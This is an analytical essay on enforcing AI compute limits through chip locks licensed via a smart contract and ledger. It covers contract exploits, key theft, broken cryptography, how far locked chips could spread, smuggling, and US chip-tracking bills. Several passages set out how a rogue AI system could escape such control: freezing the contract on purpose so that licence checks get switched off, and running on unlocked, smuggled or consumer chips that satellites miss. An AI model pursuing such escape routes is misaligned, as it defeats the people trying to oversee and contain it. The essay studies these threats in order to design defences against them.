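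### Stolen money and frozen money

In November 2025, an attacker stole more than $120 million from Balancer, a blockchain application for trading cryptocurrencies. The security company Halborn found signs that the attacker had used an AI assistant, according to *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (2026). Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a research programme at Anthropic, attribute the theft to a flaw in how Balancer's contract rounded numbers. The ledger correctly executed the faulty contract. A permission contract also does arithmetic, for example when it subtracts chip-hours from a quota. An error there could let a company exceed its quota with approvals that all look valid.

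The best-known case of frozen money is from November 2017 and involved wallet software from the company Parity. The wallets could require several people's signatures, and 587 of them relied on one shared Ethereum program that Parity had left without an owner. A user took ownership of the program and deleted it, apparently by accident. This froze about 514,000 ether, worth roughly $150 million at the time. The owners still had their keys, but their signatures had no effect because the program that checked them was gone. Ethereum's community could have restored the money by changing the ledger's rules, but a proposal to do so failed in 2018.

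For a gate, the Parity case is the more worrying of the two. The owners of those wallets lost their money, but everyone else on Ethereum carried on as before. If a permission contract froze, every lawful chip that depended on it would stop when its licence ran out. If the gate covered the equivalent of 20 million H100s, and an hour on each was worth $2, a one-day stoppage would waste $960 million of computing. That is eight times the Balancer theft, not counting the harm to people who relied on the chips.

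A rogue AI system might freeze the contract on purpose. Its own chips would stop too, but governments and companies would be under great pressure to get everyone else's running again, and the quickest way might be to switch off the licence check. The system could then run without forging a permission.

Designers can make a contract repairable by putting a proxy in front of it, a fixed address that passes requests to a program the owner can replace. But anyone who gains the power to replace the program can rewrite the rules, so the keys for changing the contract need at least as much protection as the keys for approving chips. In *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objects to smart contracts altogether, arguing that a human process is itself a security feature. A bank can reverse a mistaken payment, and a regulator can correct a mistaken refusal. A gate could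 keep some of this ability to correct mistakes by letting a group of people overrule the contract, but the more easily they can do so, the less the contract protects others from that group.

### How well AI systems find flaws in contracts

Xiao and colleagues tested AI systems on 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Each system got the contract's source code, a simulated copy of the ledger and up to eight attempts per contract. Together, ten models exploited 207 of the contracts, or 51%. Descriptions of the older attacks might have been in the models' training data, so the researchers also looked separately at attacks that happened after training. Claude Opus 4.5 exploited 13 of 20 such contracts. Over about a year, the share of these recent cases that AI systems could exploit rose from 2% to 56%.

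Every contract in that test was known to have a flaw, so the results are a poor guide to a new contract that its authors have checked. In a second, more informative experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 examined 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Each found two new exploitable flaws, worth $3,694 in total. GPT-5's search cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. A real attacker used one of the flaws four days after the AI had found it.

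Both experiments counted an attack as successful only if it made money. A flaw that let a rogue system obtain a permission, or that froze the contract, would have earned nothing, so it would not have counted. The researchers also excluded attacks that relied on stolen keys or on deceiving people.

Results from 2026 vary widely. EVMbench, by OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm, tests AI agents on 117 serious smart contract flaws (OpenAI, *Introducing EVMbench*, 2026). The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reports that GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 72% of the flaws and repaired 41.5%, while Claude Opus 4.6 was best at finding them, at 45.6%. OpenZeppelin (2026), a smart contract auditor, found that at least four flaws labelled "high severity" in the test were not exploitable in practice.

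*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) found a much larger gap between EVMBench scores and real-world performance. It tested five AI agents on 22 real incidents, with six hours for each, and none of the 110 attempts produced a profitable attack. The best agent had scored 61.1% on EVMBench's own tasks. The agents spent most of their time reading code and failed to link the several steps that a real attack needed.

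Three months later, newer models did much better on *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 541 real incidents. The best system overall, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, correctly identified the type of flaw and its location in 37.5% of the cases it was tested on. In a separate test on 200 cases, it was told the type and location and had to carry out the attack on a copy of the ledger. It obtained an average of 43.7% of the original attacker's profit, at $2.39 per case. The hints and the partial credit probably account for some of the improvement over zero. But stronger models have come out since June, so the scores may already understate what AI systems can do.

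The same system repaired only 23.4% of the flaws it was asked to fix. Huang and colleagues could test repairs in only 94 cases, largely because 388 of the 541 contracts had no proxy through which anyone could replace the code. Gemini 3.1 Pro's repairs blocked 98.9% of the attacks, but only 1.1% of the repairs also let ordinary users' transactions through. If regulators installed a repair like that in an emergency, they would themselves stop the contract from authorizing legitimate users.

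Nearly all the incidents in CyberChainBench took place within a single transaction, so the benchmark provides little evidence about slower attacks, such as manipulating a vote or exploiting a waiting period. These slower attacks might be more useful against a contract that grants permissions.

Regulators would have some advantages over the owners of a trading application. Their contract could be short, since it would mainly count approvals and track quotas, and they could have AI systems attack it before any chip relied on it. At $1.22 a run, a thousand attempts would cost $1,220. But *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* points out that contracts normally can't be changed after release and that attackers can study their published code. A contract that passed every test in 2027 would still have to withstand attacks by the AI systems of 2032. Hiding the code on a permissioned ledger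 would slow attackers, but it would also prevent the public from checking the code.

### Five of nine keys in one company's reach

Thieves have defeated a five-of-nine arrangement. Ronin, a ledger built for the online game Axie Infinity, released money to Ethereum only if five of nine validators signed. Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of the validators. In late 2021, a separate organisation that ran a fifth validator let Sky Mavis temporarily sign on its behalf. This permission ended that December, but nobody removed the company's access. Thieves who broke into Sky Mavis's systems in March 2022 could thus produce five signatures, and they took about $600 million. Nobody noticed for six days, until a customer tried to withdraw money and couldn't.

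Ronin's users could learn little about its security from the number of keys, because one company's systems gave access to five of them. Regulators who lend one another signing powers, perhaps to cover a holiday or an emergency, should make the loan expire automatically. Somebody also has to compare the keys' signatures with the regulators' decisions, because a thief who went unnoticed for six days could issue 144 successive hourly licences for the same chip.

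Petrie recommends keeping keys in hardware security modules, devices that create a key internally and sign messages without ever releasing it. An intruder who takes over the server connected to one can't copy the key, but can use the device to sign messages for as long as the access lasts, because the device has no way to check whether a licence should be granted.

The people who approve each signature can be deceived about what they are signing. In February 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion after attackers altered the web software that its signers used. The signers saw an ordinary transfer but approved a different one. Nine regulators who all read requests through the same program would be exposed to the same attack, however well they guarded their keys. Each regulator should check the message on a separate machine, with software from a different supplier.

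Petrie also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips. If a million chips are divided into 20 batches, a thief with one batch's key can unlock 50,000 chips instead of all of them. But in Petrie's main design, the public key is part of the chip's wiring, so each new key requires changing the masks that print the circuit, which would make small batches expensive. Separate keys would also undermine Buterin's all-or-nothing signature, because the signers could renew one batch and let another stop.

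Losing the keys would be as serious as losing the contract. Petrie warns that an attacker who destroyed every copy would permanently disable the chips. Storing encrypted backups in several distant places would guard against this, although each backup would give attackers another copy to steal.

Regulators who hold shares of a threshold key can replace their shares without changing the key that the chips recognise. They jointly compute nine new shares of the same private key and destroy the old ones. This is useful when a regulator leaves the group, because the key built into the chips can't be changed. It also means that a thief who has collected three old shares can't combine them with new ones. But if five regulators secretly keep their old shares, they can still use them to produce valid licences.

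### The findings of December 2026

Good contracts and well-guarded keys don't help if someone can forge a signature without the key. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so a software patch that keeps the same algorithm won't remove them. The companies said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers and relies on different mathematics. They are withholding their methods and plan to move their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027.

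Two days earlier, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had confirmed that a discovery existed. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. Whitehouse would not identify the algorithms, but he saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery.

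The announcements don't show that blockchain signatures are broken, because nobody has publicly named an algorithm. The most specific public advice is from Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who said he had been briefed. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes him as telling people to assume that the problem covers anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two common families of public-key cryptography. Prince was advising caution, not announcing which algorithms had failed. But designers of a gate would be unwise to ignore him, because Bitcoin and Ethereum accounts use elliptic-curve signatures, and so does Petrie's main security block.

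The damage a forger could do would depend on which signatures were weak. With a data centre's signature, a forger could only submit false requests, which the regulators might still refuse. Forging the regulators' approvals would yield real permissions from the contract, though others could see them on the ledger. A forger of licences could use them on the chips without going through the contract or the ledger, unless the chips also required proof of publication. If the ledger's maintainers used the same weak algorithm, the forger could fake that proof too.

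### A key that nobody can replace

The usual response to a weak algorithm is to replace it. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) describes the ability to do this as an important part of moving to post-quantum cryptography. Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that the US National Security Agency also urged operators of sensitive networks to build in this ability. A chip whose algorithm and public key are part of its wiring can't change its algorithm through a software update, as a website can.

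Petrie wired in the key because if a chip accepts new keys, whoever can send it one can take over the gate. The chipmaker NXP warns that making cryptography replaceable can add complexity and new vulnerabilities, and that a device must accept changes only from an authenticated source and never switch to weaker cryptography. The device normally authenticates the source by checking a signature on the update. If that signature uses an algorithm that has been broken, an attacker can forge it and install their own key.

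With a fixed key, attackers have no update to forge, but a broken algorithm would unlock every chip that used it, and nobody could lock them again. Encryption Consulting's *Navigating Hardware Barriers in the Path to Crypto-Agility* explains that hardware built to speed up cryptography generally can't be updated after it is installed. A security block also lacks the slower software that an ordinary device can fall back on.

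The problem lasts as long as the chips are in use. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with locks would displace older ones only in the early 2030s. If chips stay in service for five years, some of those with locks would still be running in the late 2030s, protected by an algorithm that their designers chose a decade earlier.

A compromise is to keep one small part of the chip fixed and use it to protect updates to the rest. Maciu, in a presentation for the security company PQShield, recommends this arrangement and expects many of the first post-quantum implementations to be vulnerable. Programs and circuits can contain mistakes even when the algorithm they implement is sound. The fixed part could check updates with two unrelated algorithms and accept only those that pass both. An attacker would then have to break both algorithms, but the chip maker or regulators who held the two update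 keys could still change the rules.

### Mixing the locks

Petrie's suggestion of mixing several kinds of security block on each chip would also limit the damage from a broken algorithm. Some blocks would use elliptic-curve cryptography, some would use post-quantum signatures, and some would use no cryptography. Others would use AES-256, a widely used cipher that involves no public key, and a secret shared with the licensing authority.

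Suppose a chip has 10,000 blocks, of which 4,000 use elliptic curves, 3,000 use post-quantum signatures and 3,000 rely on shared secrets. Someone who learned to forge elliptic-curve signatures could unlock 4,000 blocks, but the circuits behind the other 6,000 would stay off. Petrie argues that a computation goes wrong if any local part of the chip fails, so even fewer locked blocks might be enough to disrupt it, if programmers couldn't route the work around them.

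Mixing three kinds of block also creates more ways for a lawful owner's chip to stop working, because the owner would need valid licences for all three. If the authority lost one set of keys, or one of the designs had a fault, the chip would stop even though the other two worked. Regulators could lower the risk of losing keys by keeping more backups, but thieves would then have more copies to steal.

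Shared secrets also make it hard to divide control among several parties. At 256 bits for each block, the secrets for 3,000 blocks on each of a million chips would fill a 96-gigabyte file, and anyone who copied it could issue licences for those blocks. Nine regulators could split the secrets among themselves, but producing each licence would then take a more complex joint calculation than an ordinary threshold signature. Outsiders also couldn't check the licences, because checking one requires knowing the secret.

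Post-quantum signatures avoid these problems but need more resources. The smallest version of ML-DSA, one of the US standards, has signatures of 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a typical elliptic-curve signature. For 2,000 licences, a chip would download about 5 megabytes a day, which is no obstacle. The circuits are a bigger concern. Encryption Consulting reports that setting up one secure connection with post-quantum cryptography can take about 35% of the memory of a mid-range microcontroller, compared with about 1% for elliptic curves. Petrie's estimate of 40,000 transistors per block is for elliptic curves, so a chip would probably have to hold fewer post-quantum blocks or give them more space.

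### When the ledger will be ready

The ledger also has to change, and its users have to move together. Ethereum's draft plan for upgrades through 2029 makes resistance to quantum computers a priority, according to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin puts privacy and quantum resistance front and center* (2026). The plan Buterin published in 2023 did not include the subject. The Block describes the current plan as a living draft, not a fixed schedule, and notes that critics have faulted the Ethereum Foundation for delays. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems at least two years before Ethereum's planning period ends.

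A permissioned ledger would be easier to change, because nine maintainers can agree on a date and replace their software. This helps if the gate has to be ready soon. Chips that read the ledger themselves would still need to recognise the maintainers' new signatures. If the chips accepted only ordinary licences, the regulators could upgrade the ledger without changing the chips, but a weakness in the licence signatures would remain.

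### Proving that the code is correct

AI systems can also help defenders by writing mathematical proofs that a program has a stated property, like those Tegmark and Omohundro want chips to require. Writing such proofs used to be extremely laborious. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system core, took about 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described a project with Theorem in which Claude wrote proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs it had found.

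A permission contract is a good candidate for formal verification because it can be short and its most important rules are easy to state. Regulators could ask for a proof that no chip-hours are approved without five signatures and that the total never exceeds the quota. Proving the quota rule would exclude rounding errors that let a company exceed its limit. Buterin expects AI to help verify everything on Ethereum, including the software that runs the contracts.

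But somebody has to choose what to prove. A contract that refuses every request satisfies both of those rules. To rule out a freeze like Parity's, the regulators would also need a proof that any five of them can always renew a permission and that nobody can delete a program the contract relies on. Researchers are trying to use AI for this step too. *Towards LLM-assisted High-Quality Property Generation for Solidity Smart Contracts* (2026) compares how well different models write the properties that a contract should satisfy. If a model misses a property, the contract may still have a serious flaw after every property on the list has been proved.

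Proofs can also cover less than they seem to. One of Anthropic's examples shows that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error, but only if they run a single thread and their input is below a set size. More broadly, Allen and colleagues point out that ledgers and similar systems can guarantee that a program ran as written, but not that it matches what people intended. No proof about the contract would have stopped the Bybit theft, in which the signers approved something they had not understood. A proof that the contract accepts only valid signatures also assumes that nobody can forge one. If the signature algorithm turned out to be weak, the contract would accept forgeries even though the proof was still correct.

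## How much of the world's computing power could the gate cover?

The gate does not cover any chips so far. Even if chip makers put a lock in every AI chip they sold from now on, the chips already in data centres would keep working without permission, and a rogue system could look for those. The gate's value therefore depends on how many unlocked chips remain, who has them, and whether anyone can find them.

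### Who owns the chips, and where they are

Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI to count 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. The unit is probably the computing power of one H100 rather than a physical chip, because the count is so close to Epoch AI's total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million, or 78%, to the companies that own them, and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

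Finding the buildings that house the chips is harder. Epoch AI has identified facilities that hold only 15% of them, or about 3 million. It looked only for large sites that it could confirm from permits, company documents and satellite images, so a government that could demand records would find many more. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could also trace many of the other chips, which would leave roughly a million, or 5% of the total, unaccounted for. But even that many would fill a thousand data centres of 1,000 chips each.

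Koopmanschap and Barten divide the control of chips into three problems: keeping controlled chips from doing anything forbidden (preventing escape), keeping new chips from reaching anyone outside the system (preventing uncontrolled acquisition), and finding the chips that are already outside it (detecting hidden capacity). They reviewed eight sets of proposals for international agreements on AI and found that most of the attention went to preventing escape.

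A lock built into the chip helps to prevent both escape and uncontrolled acquisition, because it stays with the chip wherever the chip goes. As crude last resorts, inspectors can cut the power to a known facility to counter an escape, and governments can halt the production of new chips to counter uncontrolled acquisition. None of these measures helps with hidden capacity, because old chips have no lock and inspectors can't cut the power to a building they haven't found.

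### Why small facilities are hard to find

Satellites can find a large AI data centre mainly by its cooling equipment. A facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and fits into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, but it needs an array of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so the facility looks unusual from above. A facility with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A hundred H100s fit into a 12-metre container cooled by air-conditioning units of a type found on 43% of US commercial buildings.

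The 10-megawatt figure comes from a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. It recognised every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better. Electricity records don't help much, because cryptocurrency mines, paper mills and chemical plants also draw 10 megawatts around the clock, and millions of ordinary businesses each use about as much power as a container of 100 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out that facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could go undiscovered if their owners actively hide the chips.

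Some of the proposed agreements would regulate much smaller clusters than satellites can reliably find. One would require a licence for clusters that can perform at least 10^18 operations a second, which takes about 1,000 H100s. Another would set the threshold at 10^17, or about 100 H100s, and a third would monitor clusters of as few as 16. As algorithms improve, the rules would have to cover ever smaller facilities, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to fail before the other two kinds of control. Detection already fails against a rogue system that only needs to keep running, because a single A100 can be enough for that.

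### How long the locks would take to spread

Suppose that from a certain day every new chip has a lock, that nobody retires an old chip, and that the world's total computing power doubles every year. After t years, the old chips make up 2^(−t) of the total, so the gated share is

G = 1 − 2^(−t).

The share reaches 75% after two years, 90% after 3.3 years and 99% after 6.6 years. If the total grows by a factor g each year, g replaces the 2. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling roughly every seven months. That pace may not last, because it requires ever more money and electricity, so the table also includes a slower case.

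| Yearly growth in total computing power | Gated share after two years | Time to reach 90% | Time to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 56% | 5.7 years | 11.4 years |
| 2-fold | 75% | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 3.3-fold | 91% | 1.9 years | 3.9 years |

The gate would have to cover at least 90 to 99% of the world's computing power to cut it by that much, as Buterin wants in *d/acc*. Coverage would begin only when locked chips go on sale, after the one to four years that Petrie and Aarne allow for adding their design to the leading chips. If that work began in January 2027, coverage would reach 90% between late 2029 and spring 2034, and 99% between late 2031 and summer 2037, depending on the design time and on whether the world's computing power grows 3.3-fold or 2-fold a year.

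These percentages can be misleading because the old chips still exist. If the locks had started when the total was 20.2 million H100-equivalents, reaching 99% coverage would take a total of about 2 billion, and the original 20.2 million would still be unlocked. A later start would leave more unlocked. If the total doubled every year, waiting three years before selling the first locked chip would leave about 160 million H100-equivalents without a lock.

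Unlocked chips matter most during a worldwide pause, because the pause would stop the defenders' locked chips too. The unlocked chips would then be nearly all the AI computing power still running in the world, and a rogue system that controlled many of them would become stronger relative to everyone else.

Old chips wear out, and if owners replaced every chip after five years, the last unlocked ones would be gone five years after the locks began. But unlocked chips, which run without anyone's permission, would become more valuable as they grew scarce, and some owners would keep theirs running longer or sell them to people who wanted to avoid the locks. Governments could buy old chips and dismantle them, at least where they knew the owner.

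The model also assumes that every new chip has a lock. If some countries or companies stay outside the scheme, the gated share of the world's computing power cannot exceed the share inside it. China's 1.12 million chips are 5.5% of Epoch AI's total. If China stayed out and kept that share, coverage could not pass 94.5%, and with yearly doubling it would take 4.4 years to reach 90%. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a different Epoch AI dataset, on large GPU clusters, which puts China at about 15% of the world's performance. On that figure, coverage would stop at 85%, below the bottom of Buterin's range. A 99% cut is impossible without China on either figure. The first figure covers chips that Chinese owners hold and the second covers the performance of clusters in China, and it isn't clear which is the better guide to the 2030s.

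### Smuggled chips, gaming cards and cheaper AI

Smuggling would weaken a gate less than it weakens export controls, because a smuggled chip with a lock still needs a licence. But smuggling can move an unlocked chip from an owner regulators know to one they don't.

Known smuggling cases involve few chips compared with the world's stock. Gomes cites a network that, according to the US Justice Department, smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company within six months. At that price, about $37,500 a chip, the first network moved about 4,300 chips. Together, the two cases account for about 0.06% of the world's total, which would hardly change the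 coverage figures. But 12,000 such chips could run 12,000 copies of the model that Air and colleagues tested.

Nobody knows how many cases remain undiscovered. In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) recounts that by 3 December 2026 he had changed his mind and told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes a grey market growing faster than the agencies meant to contain it.

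Consumer hardware is a larger gap, partly by design, because Buterin's scheme would exempt consumer devices. The count of 20.2 million leaves out gaming cards and ordinary processors. Gomes notes that free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio already let people run compressed versions of open models on their own machines, where no cloud company can see what they are doing. With this exemption, a small rogue system could still run on many consumer machines even if the gate covered every data-centre chip.

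Training is harder to do on scattered hardware, but developers are getting better at it. In March 2026, the Templar project released Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters that participants had trained over the ordinary internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text). By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, the run took

6 × 72 × 10^9 × 1.1 × 10^12 ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 operations.

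This is about a twentieth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and a data centre with 1,000 H100s could do that much computation in under six days at full speed. The leading companies' training runs are far larger. Spreading a run over the internet doesn't defeat a chip lock, since each chip needs its licence wherever it is. The danger comes from unlocked chips, because a hundred owners with a container of 100 H100s each would together have as many chips as a 10-megawatt data centre, and satellites would probably miss all of them.

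The cost of a given level of AI ability is also falling quickly. Gomes cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Hardware costs fell by about 30% a year, which alone would only have halved the price over that time. The rest must have come mostly from better models and software, and perhaps from thinner profit margins.

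The number of unlocked chips would stay the same, but they would become more useful, because old chips benefit from better models and software as much as new ones do. Epoch AI found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. At the slow end, the yearly fall would still be about 6.3-fold without cheaper hardware (9 × 0.7 = 6.3). If all of that came from efficiency, after three years an unlocked chip could do the same task 250 times as often as on the day the locks began.

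Buterin expects laptops to catch up with today's supercomputers in about five years, though he gives no calculation. If he is right, exempt laptops could run the kind of system that prompted governments to build the gate, and could do so before the gate covered 99% of the world's computing power. Coverage would reach 99% first only if computing power kept growing near its recent pace and chip makers finished their designs within about a year. The gate would still restrict the newest and largest systems, which need more computing power than any laptop has.

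### The few companies that would have to agree

High coverage seems achievable mainly because so few companies make the chips. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging method that joins them to their memory. Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative at a comparable scale or yield. They think secret factories could not make frontier AI chips today and expect this to hold for some years. A rule that applied to TSMC and its main customers would therefore cover nearly every new chip outside China.

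Concentrated ownership could shorten the wait. Suppose the five companies that hold 71% of the world's AI computing power added licence checks to all their existing chips through firmware, which may be possible on some models. Only 29% would then be unlocked on the first day, and the gated share would be

G = 1 − 0.29 × 2^(−t).

If computing power doubled every year, coverage would reach 90% after 1.5 years instead of 3.3, and 99% after 4.9 years instead of 6.6. But these five companies would probably notice a rogue system sooner than most other owners would. The remaining 29% includes the smaller clouds and unknown owners that a rogue system would be more likely to use, so covering the first 71% would reduce the danger by less than 71%.

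### What the US Congress is about to require

A government can easily regulate a few companies, and the US government is close to regulating where their chips go. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says the act would require advanced AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export, such as periodic check-ins with a server that confirm where the chip is. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version that would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. On-site audits can count as a mechanism, so a chip might need no new technology. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits rather than random ones, which would let a smuggler move the chips out before the auditors arrived.

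Supporters then tried to attach the measure to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Chow reported the move and China's objection in July, in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Five days later, a senior House Republican released the bill's text (US House of Representatives, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026).

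A US defense bill includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*. The report came out the day the bill was released, before the House had voted. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told them that the bill would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. That requirement is closer to a gate at the cloud account, though its purpose is to keep China from renting chips it can't buy. Some kind of tracking mandate now looks likely.

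The chip industry has opposed the tracking mandates. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, gave a different account to MIT Technology Review, which published it on 12 November. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) quotes him as saying that Nvidia's private reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". The only evidence is Foster's memory of the conversation, because he said the company never put anything in writing, and Nvidia did not answer the magazine's questions.

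Nvidia's conduct makes Foster's account more believable. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require AI cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for US auditors. The tool is already in use on more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, though that is only about half a percent of the world's total if each counts as one H100.

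### Why tracking is much less than a licence to run

The most promising kind of tracking measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A server at a known location sends the chip a nonce, which the chip signs and sends back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the answer arrives after six milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 600 kilometres from the server. An owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer. The method fails if somebody extracts the chip's private key, because a different computer in the right city could then answer for it. Dorsey (2026) notes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have demonstrated this check on H100s.

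The most careful assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen of CSET at Georgetown University. They compared several methods for verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and preferred these timed messages, backed up by physical inspections. They would have a certified outside organisation run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. They conclude that the system is affordable, though not cheap, and that it would give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs. They also warn that its shortcomings are significant and have had too little attention. Their findings support Foster more than the industry association on whether tracking can work, but don't strongly support either side on how well it would work.

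Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that tracking isn't feasible at scale and that a chip's location is weak evidence of who is using it. A GPU in Singapore might be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. The second objection is stronger for rogue AI. A rogue system on a rented chip in Virginia would pass every location check, because the chip is where it should be.

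A tracked chip also keeps running when it fails the check. If it stops responding, an investigator gets a lead and may visit weeks later, whereas a chip that needs a licence halts by itself. The export rule also would not cover most of the world's computing power, because chips that never leave the United States would not need the mechanism. The country has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance, by the figures Gomes cites.

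In 2025, Reuters reported that Foster was planning a bill to track chips and stop them from starting up without a proper export licence. The Chip Security Act took up only the tracking. *The Chip Security Act*, an explainer from its supporters, says the Act forbids kill switches, but the wording it quotes says only that nobody may construe the Act as requiring them. The supporters evidently think an off-switch would lose them votes.

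Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, with a check before the chip could connect, according to Newsroom America. This would be a full gate, although it targets smuggling and the published accounts of it don't mention a ledger. Tracking could make such a gate easier to introduce by giving regulators a register of chips, a signed identity for many of them and servers that the chips already contact. Chip makers would still have to provide the locks, and the timeline in the coverage model doesn't start until Congress or another government requires them.
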